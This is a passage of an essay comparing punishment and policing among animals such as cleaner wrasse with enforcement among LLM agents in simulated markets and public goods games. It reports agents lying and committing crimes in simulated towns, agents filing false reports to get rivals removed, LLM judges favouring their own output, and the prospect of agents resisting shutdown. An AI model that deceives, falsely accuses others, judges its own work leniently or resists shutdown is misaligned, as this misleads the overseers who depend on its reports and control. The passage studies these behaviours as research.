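A macaque that breaks up a fight benefits from the calm that follows. In Steven Frank's model, too, individuals police only if they share an interest in the group's success. An AI enforcer, by contrast, polices because somebody has assigned it the task. This avoids the problem of equal agents each waiting for another to take on the burden of policing. The enforcer also does not compete for rank or mates, which makes impartiality easier.

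The drawback is that an AI enforcer loses nothing by letting offences pass unless its principal notices and cares, whereas a macaque that stops policing has to live in the more violent group that results. The AI enforcer's reliability therefore depends on its principal's interests. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale, for example, may gain by tolerating a dishonest seller with high turnover.

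An assigned motive may also be easy to change. In the fishery studied in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, one sentence of framing changed how readily agents sacrificed members of the group. The market enforcer of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this problem because it was an ordinary program, not a language model, with published rules and a permanent log of its actions. However, such a program can find only the offences its programmers thought of.

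A penalty also won't deter an offender that has nothing to lose. Fines worked in the simulated market because the agents were instructed to maximise profit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents may not share the interests, such as money and freedom, that make enforcement work on people. Giving them those interests could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money might come into conflict with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

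Suspension works regardless of what the agent values. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, gives this as one reason to withdraw an offender's privileges, since withdrawal directly limits the damage the agent can do. At higher levels, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause it and fix the fault. Some of these agents keep no memory between sessions, so they could not learn from a penalty unless someone told them about it. Policing suits such agents better than punishment does, just as eating a bee's egg works even if she never notices the loss.

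### Records instead of egg marks

Insect workers recognise a queen's egg by a chemical mark that ordinary workers find hard to produce. An AI enforcer can instead use records, since a platform can log every order, payment and message that passes through it. These records show exactly which account did what, but they may not show whether the same agent is still using the account.

Even a complete log does not always show which acts were offences. In *Emergence World*, agents could punch, steal or burn buildings only by using a dedicated tool, so the log identified every such crime. No tool was dedicated to lying, so Akkil and colleagues had a language model search 70,489 recorded actions for deception, then checked the results against records of credits, votes and other events. Outside the Claude town, the model flagged 52 actions. The records confirmed that 21 were deceptive and showed that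 14 were not, while the other 17 could not be checked. Some of the mistaken flags were for agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so an enforcer that relied on the flags would have penalised witnesses.

A bee colony loses little when a worker destroys the wrong egg, but suspending the wrong account could cost its principal a day's business or more. The market enforcer's thresholds were therefore set to avoid false accusations, even though this meant missing some early collusion. In runs with any enforcement, the first penalty took effect in about the fifth round on average. The rules also blocked 244 requests for a suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

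### Are copies of a model like kin?

Many AI agents are copies of the same model, but they may lack some of the reasons that clones have to cooperate fully. Relatives who share a gene for helping tend to make similar decisions, and natural selection has given them compatible goals. They also in effect share a payoff, because the offspring of one count towards the genetic success of the other. Copies of a model probably make similar decisions in similar situations too, but their goals depend heavily on their instructions, and the payoffs go to their principals, who may be rivals.

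The public goods game from the beginning shows the difference. There, a player that contributes its 20 tokens brings each of the four players 8. Suppose that all four players are copies of one model. What a contribution is worth depends on how many of them work for the same principal:

| Agents working for the principal | Cost | Return to the principal | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | −12 |
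| 2 | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | +12 |

Every row uses the same model, so the differences between rows come only from the shared payoff. An agent that serves its principal faithfully should contribute only if at least two of the other three players also work for that principal.

Similar decisions could support cooperation in another way. Suppose the four copies serve four rival principals, and each of the other copies makes the same choice as a given agent with probability q. If the agent contributes, it can expect 8 + 24q tokens. If it keeps its tokens, it can expect 20 + 24(1 − q). Contributing is better when

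24(2q − 1) > 12

which means that q must exceed 0.75. This is Hamilton's rule for the same game, with 2q − 1 in place of relatedness. The calculation assumes that the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should do so. Different instructions from rival principals would also lower q.

So far there is little sign that copies cooperate better in practice. Ten copies of one model committed the 683 crimes in the Gemini town. In each of Borah's games, a single model played all four roles, so the kings that ruined the pool were exploiting copies of themselves. In the simulated market without rules, pairs of identical models averaged a collusion grade of 2.98, and mixed pairs averaged 3.22.

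The agents in such experiments may not know that they are dealing with copies. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game with 10 points each per round, and some were told that their opponent was the same model. Being told this raised contributions by 2 to 3 points when both agents had instructions to be selfish, but lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both had instructions to put collective welfare first. Most of these effects shrank to less than a point once the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules in every round. The opponent was really a different model, so the games test a belief about copies and not how copies interact. That belief is a poor substitute for kinship because its effect changes direction with the instructions.

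### Why a shared principal can weaken policing

Even real kinship would not guarantee good policing, since insect workers whose queen has mated only once lose relatedness by replacing a nephew with a brother. Something similar happens in the public goods game if two principals have two agents each. A principal gains 16 tokens when an enforcer makes the rival's free-rider contribute, but loses 4 when the enforcer makes its own free-rider contribute. An enforcer that serves one of the two principals would therefore do best to police the other side's agents and leave its partner alone. If all four agents had the same principal, none would have a reason to free-ride, and there would be little need for policing. A platform that also runs its own sellers is between these cases, because it shares enough interest with those sellers to favour them when they offend, but its interests still conflict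 with those of other sellers.

An enforcer that makes similar decisions to the agent it checks is also likely to miss that agent's mistakes, even when it has no stake in the outcome. Suppose a seller's agent wrongly accepts one misleading claim in ten. If a second model checked the claims and made this mistake equally often but independently, one misleading claim in a hundred would get past both. If the second model were a copy with exactly the same judgement, it would accept every misleading claim the seller's agent had accepted, so one in ten would still get through.

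### Whether models judge their own work leniently

Researchers have often reported that language models favour their own answers when they act as judges, but part of this effect comes from how it was measured. A model that cannot answer a question may also fail to identify a better answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

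Some leniency by models toward their own work remains under better controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, the preference for a model's own work was no longer significant after controls. But judges scored work labelled as their own at about 5.1 on average and work labelled as another model's at about 4.6, whether or not the label was true.

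Those experiments concern the quality of answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to policing, because it tested how ten models judged whether actions such as code changes were correct or safe. Models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier step in the conversation than when they saw the same action in a fresh context. The effect was strongest for actions they had just produced. Merely telling a model that the action came from the same model did not make it more lenient.

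This is fairly encouraging for a separate enforcer, which would normally review another agent's action in a fresh context. The medical results are less encouraging, because judges still favoured their own answers when the author's name was hidden. They also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much. A platform that wants an independent enforcer may therefore need one from a different developer, not just a different version of the model it is policing.

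## How punishment works between cleaner fish and their clients

Some of the best evidence that punishment makes animals behave better comes from the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a reef fish up to 12 centimetres long. Each cleaner keeps a small territory, called a cleaning station, where fish of many other species, called clients, come to have parasites removed from their skin. A cleaner has about 2,300 encounters with clients a day and gets nearly all its food from them.

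Both sides gain when the cleaner eats parasites. But cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that coats a client's skin and protects it against infection. Biting off mucus is cheating, and it often makes the client jolt, so observers count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat. In an experiment cited by Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, cleaners scraped indiscriminately at anaesthetised clients, which could not respond.

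Cleaners rarely cheat predatory clients, which could eat a cleaner that bit them. Most clients are not predators and have no way to cheat the cleaner in return. Their response to a bite depends on how many cleaning stations they can reach. Residents are usually small fish whose territory gives them access to only one station, and they typically chase a cleaner that bites them. Visitors range more widely and can reach several stations, so they typically swim off and use a different cleaner next time. In the formula for the selfishness an animal experiences, chasing changes z (how selfishly the cleaner behaves) and leaving changes β (how much the client deals with that cleaner).

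### Plates instead of clients

Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether punishment or partner switching makes cleaners eat against their preference. They caught 24 cleaners near Lizard Island on the Great Barrier Reef and gave them plastic plates instead of clients. Each plate held small items of plain prawn to represent mucus and items of fish flakes mixed with prawn to represent parasites. When a plate held seven of each and the cleaners' choices had no consequences, 91% of the first seven items they ate were plain prawn.

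The researchers then split the cleaners into three groups of eight and used a lever to make the plates respond differently:

- In the control group, the plate did nothing.
- In the "client flees" group, the plate disappeared as soon as the cleaner ate prawn. It came back a minute later and disappeared for two hours after the second prawn item.
- In the "client chases" group, the plate chased the cleaner around the tank for a second or two after each prawn item. After the second, it also disappeared for two hours.

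Each cleaner had six of these trials over two days, followed by a test with a plate that did not respond. In the control group, the share of prawn rose from 92% to 100%. All eight cleaners whose plates had chased them ate less prawn than at the start, as did seven of the eight whose plates had fled. The eighth did not change.

The cleaners learned quickly, in six trials, whereas many primates fail a comparable task in which they must point at the smaller of two amounts of food to receive the larger. Bshary and Grutter suggest that cleaners do well because clients respond to their choices more than 2,000 times a day. The result also shows that a client's leaving can teach cleaners to behave better, as well as protect the client.

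The experiment is weaker evidence about chasing alone, because the cleaners in the third group also lost the plate after their second prawn item and may have learned from that loss as well as from the chase. A plate also spends no energy on chasing and gains nothing from better service, so the experiment tests how punishment affects the offender but not whether the punisher benefits.

### Males that punish their partners

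A male and a female cleaner often serve the same client together. The female gets better food if she bites off some of the client's mucus, but the client may then leave, and the male loses his meal. *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2010) used this situation to test both halves of punishment in eight pairs.

The experimenters gave each pair a plate of prawn and flakes and removed it as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the removal. The experimenters offered a second plate 60 seconds after the first, and in some trials a temporary partition kept the male from chasing the female in between. The table compares results from the second plate with those from the first. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

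| | Male chased female | Partition prevented chasing |
|---|---|---|
| Prawn eaten by the female | fell (p = 0.030) | no clear change (p = 0.67) |
| Flakes the female ate per prawn item | rose (p = 0.008) | no clear change (p = 0.35) |
| Food eaten by the male | rose (p = 0.02) | no clear change (p = 1.0) |

The partition tests whether losing a plate was enough to make the female behave better. She lost the plate in both conditions but improved only when the male could chase her. The last row shows a gain for the punisher, which the 2005 experiment did not show.

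Eight pairs is a small sample, and finding a clear change in one condition but not the other doesn't directly test the difference between them. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2012) tested that difference directly with 12 new pairs. Females ate fewer flakes per prawn item when a transparent partition stopped the males from chasing them (p = 0.04). This gives the finding some support beyond the first eight pairs, though it comes from the same researchers. Redouan Bshary is an author of all the main experiments on cleaner wrasse punishment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

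The 2010 study calls this third-party punishment because the client is the one that gets bitten. But the male also loses food, so he is a victim too. This makes him more like the chimpanzees that retaliated when another chimpanzee stole their own food than like a bystander with nothing at stake.

In an experiment with 12 other pairs, the male was closer to a true bystander. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, let each female feed from a plate that her male could not reach. When she ate prawn, they removed the plate, released the male and watched for about 30 seconds. The more flakes a female had eaten before the prawn, the less likely her male was to punish her, although her cheating had not reduced his food. The males may have been continuing a habit, because the pairs had recently had 18 training rounds in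 which they shared a plate and the male lost food when the female cheated.

Males punished females according to how they had fed even in the half of trials where an opaque partition hid the female, so they could not always have been responding to the cheating itself. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that females behave differently after cheating and that males notice. Females ate an average of 4.5 flake items before turning to prawn when the male was visible through a clear partition, and 3.6 when he was hidden. In a second test, females could choose to feed behind a clear or an opaque screen. At first they favoured the opaque screen when the male was watching. But males were more likely to punish females that had fed there, and in later trials the females' preference reversed.

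### How severely males punish

Cleaner wrasses are all born female, and the largest fish in a group becomes its male. A dominant male may have up to 16 females and usually cleans with the largest of them. If she eats too well, she may grow large enough to change sex and compete with him. A male whose partner cheats can therefore lose a meal and, eventually, his position.

Discover's *The Punishment Must Fit the Crime* describes an experiment in which Nichola Raihani and colleagues varied the size of the meal. Each plate held two prawn items and either four or eight flake items. Males chased females for longer after losing a plate with more flakes, and females that had been punished more harshly were less likely to eat prawn from the next plate. *Fish weight-watchers* (2011), a press release from the Zoological Society of London, reports that the females then learned to give better service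 to high-value clients.

Males also punished large females more severely. Live Science's *Hungry Female Fish May Have Sex Change On Its Mind* reports that when the female was relatively small, males did not seem to adjust the punishment to the value of the client. The press release presents the study as the first case outside humans of a punishment that fits the crime. The punishment did fit the male's loss, but nothing in the design made a bite worse for the client on the richer plate, and a client gains nothing when the male protects his rank. If a male's interests and a client's interests diverged, the severity of his punishment would be a poor guide to how much the female had harmed the client.

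The same self-interest may explain why males are gentler with their own partners. In the 2012 study, Raihani and colleagues tested 24 females, each with her usual male and with a male stranger of about the same size. The females cooperated more with the stranger, eating more flakes per prawn item, whereas people and many other animals cooperate more with partners they know. Strangers also chased the females more. A male may lose less when his own partner cheats, because she can turn the extra food into eggs that he will fertilise. Alternatively, the strangers may have been establishing dominance, in which case their aggression should fade over time, but the trials were too short to test this.

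Punishment changes a female cleaner's behaviour only briefly. Among 269 cases in which a female had eaten prawn, harsher punishment made her less likely to do so again a minute later (p = 0.048). In a set of 509 cases, it made no detectable difference after 30 to 60 minutes (p = 0.53). Punishment with such a short effect is close to what some researchers call "harassment" and distinguish from punishment, but the distinction matters less for a cleaner than it might for a monkey. If 2,300 encounters are spread over 12 hours, there are more than three a minute, so a male can benefit even if the female's behaviour improves only very briefly.

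### Hunger and temptation

Most of these penalties deprive the offender of food, so the threat of losing a client might not deter a cleaner that has just eaten. Triki and colleagues tested this and found that it depends on how tempting the alternative is.

On a reef in Egypt, clients of 17 resident species jolted less often if the cleaner had just served at least three visitors in a row, for a minute or more in total. Visitors are large and carry many parasites, so the cleaner had probably eaten well. In three laboratory experiments with live clients, cleaners that had just eaten also caused fewer jolts than hungry ones, although damselfish, one of the three species tested, showed no clear difference.

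Experiments that offered cleaners food on plates gave inconsistent results. In 2004, well-fed cleaners ate more flakes per prawn item than hungry ones. In 2017 they ate fewer, and in early 2018 there was no clear difference. Triki and colleagues suspected that the food mixture had varied, because the research station had supplied different brands of flakes over the years without anyone recording which, and the experimenters had mixed the flakes with prawn by rough volume. They ran another experiment with weighed mixtures. When the mixture contained 40% flakes, which cleaners like less than prawn, well-fed fish cheated sooner than hungry ones. At 10% flakes, hunger made no significant difference.

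Their model explains how eating can push cheating either way. The cheating rate r settles where the benefit of cheating equals its cost:

1 − e^(−10e^(−γx)) = r(1 − e^(−10e^(−10x)))

Here x is how much the cleaner has eaten, and γ is the quality of the less preferred food. As x rises, the cleaner gains less from a bite of prawn, but it also loses less when the plate disappears. Whether r rises or falls depends on which of the two shrinks faster. For a cleaner that has eaten nothing, r is about 1 whatever the value of γ. At x = 0.3, r falls to 0.06 if the less preferred food is good (γ = 20) but rises to 2.3 if it is poor (γ = 5). r can exceed 1 because it is a relative rate, not a probability.

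The problem with the recipe also limits what researchers can conclude from the older plate experiments. Comparisons within each experiment still hold, because fish in different conditions faced comparable food. But the amount of cheating on a plate depends partly on how unpleasant the flakes were, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how often cleaners cheat real clients or how strongly real chasing restrains them.

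### Restraint within a single visit

A cleaner makes many decisions during one visit, and the client can leave after any of them. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, modelled how cheating should change as the visit goes on. At time t, a client with need k gains k − t from staying, because fewer and fewer parasites remain. If the cleaner exploits it at rate x(t), the client leaves once

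k − t ≤ x(t)

A client with a need of 0.5 would stay until time 0.5 if the cleaner never cheated. If the cleaner cheats at a steady rate of 0.25, the client leaves at 0.25 and the cleaner has gained 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. At a rate of 0.4, the client leaves at 0.1 and the cleaner gains only 0.04. Too much cheating therefore reduces the cleaner's gain, but the cleaner does not know the client's need and so cannot calculate the best rate. It does best to cheat most at the start, when clients have the most to gain from staying, and to cheat less as their tolerance falls.

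Pessina and colleagues filmed two cleaner species on reefs at Moorea in French Polynesia and selected visits in which the client jolted at least twice. The time between the first and second jolts was on average 38% longer than the time before the first in the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, and 89% longer in its relative *Labroides bicolor*. In the laboratory, 12 fish of each species fed from plates with 15 flake items and three prawn items. Each time a fish ate prawn, the experimenter removed the plate with 50% probability. Both species ate more flakes between the first and second prawn items than before the first.

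The laboratory result may be partly due to the experimenters not replacing the prawn as it was eaten. Suppose a fish picks items at random but is twice as likely to take any given prawn item as any given flake item. It will eat an average of 2.1 flake items before its first prawn item and another 2.6 before its second, only because prawn has become scarcer. The films do not have this weakness, because on a real client the parasites run out while mucus remains, which should make cheating more frequent as the visit goes on.

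*L. bicolor* is the more informative species because adults roam over large areas and may never meet the same client again. The prospect of future visits therefore gives them little reason to hold back. The model has no future visits either, so some restraint requires only a partner that can end the current visit. Repeated visits still seem to affect how much cleaners cheat, since *L. bicolor* cheats more than the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, and cheats less in the core of its range, where it is more likely to meet a client again. The model includes only clients that leave, so it does not show how being chased would change a cleaner's decisions during a visit.

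### Cleaners that clients do not chase

In the Caribbean, small fish called cleaning gobies do similar work, apparently without punishment. *The cleaning goby mutualism* (Soares, Côté and colleagues, 2008) followed 330 clients of 12 species on reefs in Barbados for a total of 177 hours. Clients jolted in 41% of visits, so the gobies were biting them. No client chased a goby after a jolt, even if it had few other cleaners to choose from, and in 93% of cases the client left.

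The clients did not clearly avoid gobies that had bitten them either. Among those with a wide choice of cleaners, 31% returned to the same one after a bad visit and 39% after a good one. Among those with little choice, the figures were 33% and 50%. Partner choice would produce differences in this direction, but neither was statistically significant, and the samples were small enough to miss a moderate effect. *Indo-Pacific parrotfish exert partner choice in interactions cleanerfish* also supports the contrast with the Indo-Pacific, reporting that parrotfish there choose between cleaners while Caribbean parrotfish do not.

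The most likely reason is that gobies have less to gain by cheating. Soares, Côté and colleagues (2010), in *Caribbean Cleaning Gobies Prefer Client Ectoparasites Over Mucus*, offered 13 gobies a plate with four parasites, two pieces of mucus and two of boiled flour. The gobies showed no clear preference in the first two items they ate. In the first four, they chose parasites more often than mucus or flour, after allowing for the larger number of parasites on offer. They ate mucus about as often as flour.

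If gobies start eating mucus only when they run out of parasites, a client is unlikely to be bitten at the start of a visit and can take the first painful bite as a sign that its parasites are gone. Cleaner wrasses do the reverse and cheat most at the start. This would also explain why clients don't need to punish gobies, even though gobies bite in four visits out of ten.

The preference test was small, and other differences could also matter. Gobies grow to only about 4 centimetres, so their bites may do too little harm to be worth a chase. Caribbean fish also carry fewer parasites than fish in Australia, so most of them probably visit cleaners less often. A goby might therefore forget a chase before the same client returns.

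### When punishing pays

A punisher gains if the cost of punishing is less than what it can expect to get back:

c < p × s × G

Here c is what the punisher loses by punishing, p is the chance that the offender reforms, G is the total later gain if it does, and s is the punisher's share of that gain. Suppose a male cleaner loses the equivalent of one food item by chasing his partner. The chase has a 40% chance of making the partner behave with the next ten clients they share, and he would then eat one extra item from each. No other punisher shares this gain, and the clients' own benefit doesn't reduce it, so s is 1. His expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4 items, against a loss of one.

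Now suppose a parasite bites a fish in a shoal of 50. As before, a fish loses one item by chasing and has a 40% chance of driving the parasite away, which would save the shoal ten items. If the parasite picks its victims at random, the fish that chases it gets a fiftieth of the benefit. Its expected return is 0.4 × 10/50 = 0.08 items, less than the one it loses, so it does better to leave the chasing to another fish. With these figures, a fish would gain by chasing only in a group of fewer than four.

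Sabre-tooth blennies, small fish that sneak up on others and bite off pieces of skin, scales and mucus, offer a test of how punishment works. They provide no service, so the best a victim can hope for is that the blenny will attack something else. *Interactions Between Sabre-Tooth Blennies and Their Reef Fish Victims* (Bshary and Bshary, 2010) reports 1,932 encounters at 12 reef patches in Egypt. Residents chased blennies more than visitors did, even among species of similar size. Among residents, members of more abundant species chased less often, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.49.

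These correlations fit the calculation, but fish in large groups may also chase less because each of them gets bitten less often. Fish in groups of about 40 to 60 also still chased blennies roughly half the time, far more than the calculation predicts. Later experiments suggest this may be because blennies seem able to tell a fish that chases them from a similar-looking fish that does not, and prefer to bite the one that does not. The fish that chases then keeps more than an equal share of the benefit. If it kept a third, its expected return would be 0.4 × 10/3 = 1.3 items, enough to make up for what it loses by chasing. So a large group is an obstacle to punishment only when the offender treats all its members alike.

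Punishment by client fish also depends on the punisher itself benefiting. Cleaners can recognise individual clients, so a resident that chases its cleaner can get better service without sharing the improvement with every other client. It also meets the same cleaner again soon enough to benefit. A visitor that goes to another station next time would do the chasing while other clients got the benefit, so it makes sense that visitors swim off instead.

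Punishment is more likely to reform an offender that can learn what it did wrong. Cleaners can connect the penalty to the bite unusually easily because it follows within seconds. The plate experiments kept this timing but removed many things that might confuse a cleaner on a reef, such as a client leaving because it has no parasites left.

Retaliation can make punishing a net loss. In the 2012 experiment, male cleaners were on average 1.2 centimetres longer than the females, and females do not punish males. When the researchers paired one female with an unfamiliar male only half a centimetre longer than she was, she immediately became dominant over him, and they left that pair out of the analysis. In the example above, if the target retaliated half the time and made the punisher lose eight items of food each time, the male's expected loss would rise from one item to five, more than the four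 he could hope to gain. People face retaliation more often than male cleaners do. Raihani and Bshary conclude from experiments and everyday settings that punishment among humans often provokes retaliation, and that many punishers want to get even with the target or come out ahead, whether or not the target reforms.

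## Whether AI agents punish, and whether punishment changes them

A male cleaner wrasse spends a little effort chasing a female partner that cheats, and she then behaves better for a short time. Language-model agents also sometimes give up some of their own payoff to penalise one another, but there is little experimental evidence so far that the penalised agents then contribute more.

### Agents that learn from a penalty

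Earlier artificial agents responded to penalties almost automatically. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that score well, so it takes penalised actions less often. The subordinates in Rachum and colleagues' populations learned to yield in this way.

Imitation can do the same work. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten simple agents that fish in one lake and follow fixed rules. An agent can pay to fine another that has caught more than the group's limit. Each agent i also meets a random agent k and copies its habits with probability

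1/(1 + e^(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

where P is an agent's average wealth and δ sets how much wealth matters. An agent copies an equally wealthy one half the time. With δ at 0.1, a fine that leaves k 10 units poorer than i lowers the chance that i copies k to 27%. Habits that attract fines therefore spread less, although no agent needs to understand why. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the agents used up the fish sooner.

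A language-model agent usually has neither process while it plays. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, stay fixed, so a fine can affect its next move only as text that it reads. Gupta and colleagues also ran the lake simulation with seven language models. Some runs removed social learning or group voting, but none removed only punishment, so they do not show whether fines worked.

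### The same game with and without punishment

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* offers the most direct comparison. Its agents played the public goods game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. In one version, after seeing what the others had contributed, an agent could punish each group member by assigning them up to 10 points. Each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it. All the agents were open-weight Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

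| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

People end up contributing about 15 tokens when they can punish, compared with about 3 when they cannot. Part of that gain comes from preventing a decline, since people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens each round without punishment. The models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose, so there was less decline to prevent. This could explain a smaller gain, but the largest model ended at 8 tokens out of 20 and could have contributed much more.

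The last column of the table shows whom the agents punished. A positive number means that high contributors received more punishment, as happened with the models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model punished low contributors more. Withholding a token saves a player 0.6 tokens in this game. If the column counts punishment points, each of which removed three tokens, then withholding a token in a group of agents running the largest model brought an average penalty of 0.75 tokens. In that case, agents would have ended up with more tokens by contributing, but contributions did not rise.

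People who punish high contributors are often free-riders taking revenge. The models showed almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Agents with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors even in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge. The lack of retaliation makes punishing safer for these agents than for a low-ranking monkey. It is also consistent with the agents hardly reacting to punishment at all.

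Renaming the penalty changed contributions, but harsher names did not reliably lower them. The study used "deductions", "fees", "points" or "punishment" for the same costly points. At 14 billion parameters, agents contributed 5.9 tokens in the final round under the name "points" and 10.7 under "punishment". That difference is more than twice the drop that the study attributes to the punishment stage at this size. At 7 billion parameters, agents who could charge "fees" contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than those without any penalty. The results are therefore good evidence that punishment failed to help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

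The study attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of the sanction, though it did not vary that cost. It treats the targeting of high contributors as a secondary finding that needs replication, because the pattern changed with model size and wording. The program that converted the agents' replies into numbers recorded zero punishment for any reply it could not read, so the agents may have punished more than the data suggest.

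### Fines, rewards and bad ratings

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in a similar way. Two groups of five agents shared a pool of 100 tokens over five rounds. Each agent could take up to 10 tokens per round, and the game tripled whatever remained and divided it among all ten. In a second version, an agent could spend one token to take two from a member of its own group. On a scale from 0 (the best joint outcome) to 1 (the selfish outcome), play was about 0.05 closer to the selfish end with sanctions than without. Among people, sanctions reduce the amount taken by 30% to 60%. The design may have contributed to the agents' result, because they could not sanction the other group, and any restraint by their own group left more for the other group to take.

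In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or removed three as a punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 regular tokens on average, slightly more than people did, while punishing only 6 times for every 100 rewards.

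The payoffs indicate that some models did spend tokens on punishment. Agents using o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always joined the sanctioning group and contributed 11.1 tokens on average. Without punishment, they would have earned about 46.6 tokens per round, since rewards only move tokens between agents, but they earned about 41.5. Each token spent on punishing destroys four tokens in total, so these agents must have spent roughly one token each per round. Their contributions still stayed nearly constant.

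Punishment looks more damaging in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, where four different models played ten rounds together. When the agents could first send a single word to the group, their contributions rose from 48% to 71% of their tokens, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128. If nobody had contributed or punished, each would have earned 200. According to the paper, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With the multiplier on contributions increased from 1.6 to 4.0, communication raised contributions to 100% and earnings from 458 to 480. These figures are puzzling because ten rounds of full contribution without punishment should earn 800 tokens under the stated rules. Every version included a punishment stage, so the study cannot show how the agents would have behaved without it.

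Bad ratings, a milder sanction, also did little. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) divided 12 agents into groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. The models were GPT-4o-mini and three small open-weight models. Agents rated their groupmates, and those with low ratings were less likely to be chosen for later groups. Agents that contributed less than their groupmates did receive worse ratings, but the estimated correction in their next contribution was only 0.068, not clearly different from zero. Group discussion added 0.390 to that correction.

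The economist Hugo Dante reports a more favourable result in *From Swords to Syntax* (2025), which compares agents that share a resource with and without sanctions. In the dissertation *Behavior in Silico*, Dante reports that language-model agents reproduced the central results of a 1992 experiment by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner. In that experiment, people managed a shared resource best when they could talk and choose their own system of fines. The models' training data probably included this famous result, so the agents may have repeated a known pattern without responding to the fines themselves. Gupta and colleagues left the payoffs out of their agents' instructions partly to guard against this.

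A sanction can also protect a shared resource without changing the offender. *Restitution Over Deterrence* reports that a single greedy outsider emptied a shared fishery within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. When a majority could vote to return the offender's catch to the pool immediately, results improved 2.7 to 4.3 times across four families of models. This is policing, like the eating of workers' eggs, and it works whether or not the offender changes. Removing offenders doesn't require reforming them either, but it can be abused. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that badly behaved agents filed false reports to have their competitors removed.

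### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement concerns how readily agents cooperate in the first place, and the instructions can change that completely. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 at the end, a catastrophe destroyed all their savings with probability p. If the agents split the 120 equally, each keeps 20 units, and if none of them contributes, each keeps an expected 40(1 − p). Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p exceeds one half, and it achieves nothing when p is zero.

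The researchers compared a neutral prompt with one that also told each agent to care only about its own final payoff. The table gives the average contribution out of 40:

| Model | Neutral prompt, no risk | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
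| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Adding one statement of the goal stopped two models from wasting nearly half their money. Studies of the same model may therefore find very different amounts of free-riding depending on whether they state such a goal.

The length of the game also affects cooperation. *CoopEval* finds that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, whereas most models in Huynh's ten-round game contributed their share. The largest Qwen 2.5 model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. It usually kept contributing in a round it knew was the last, while Qwen3-235B tended to stop.

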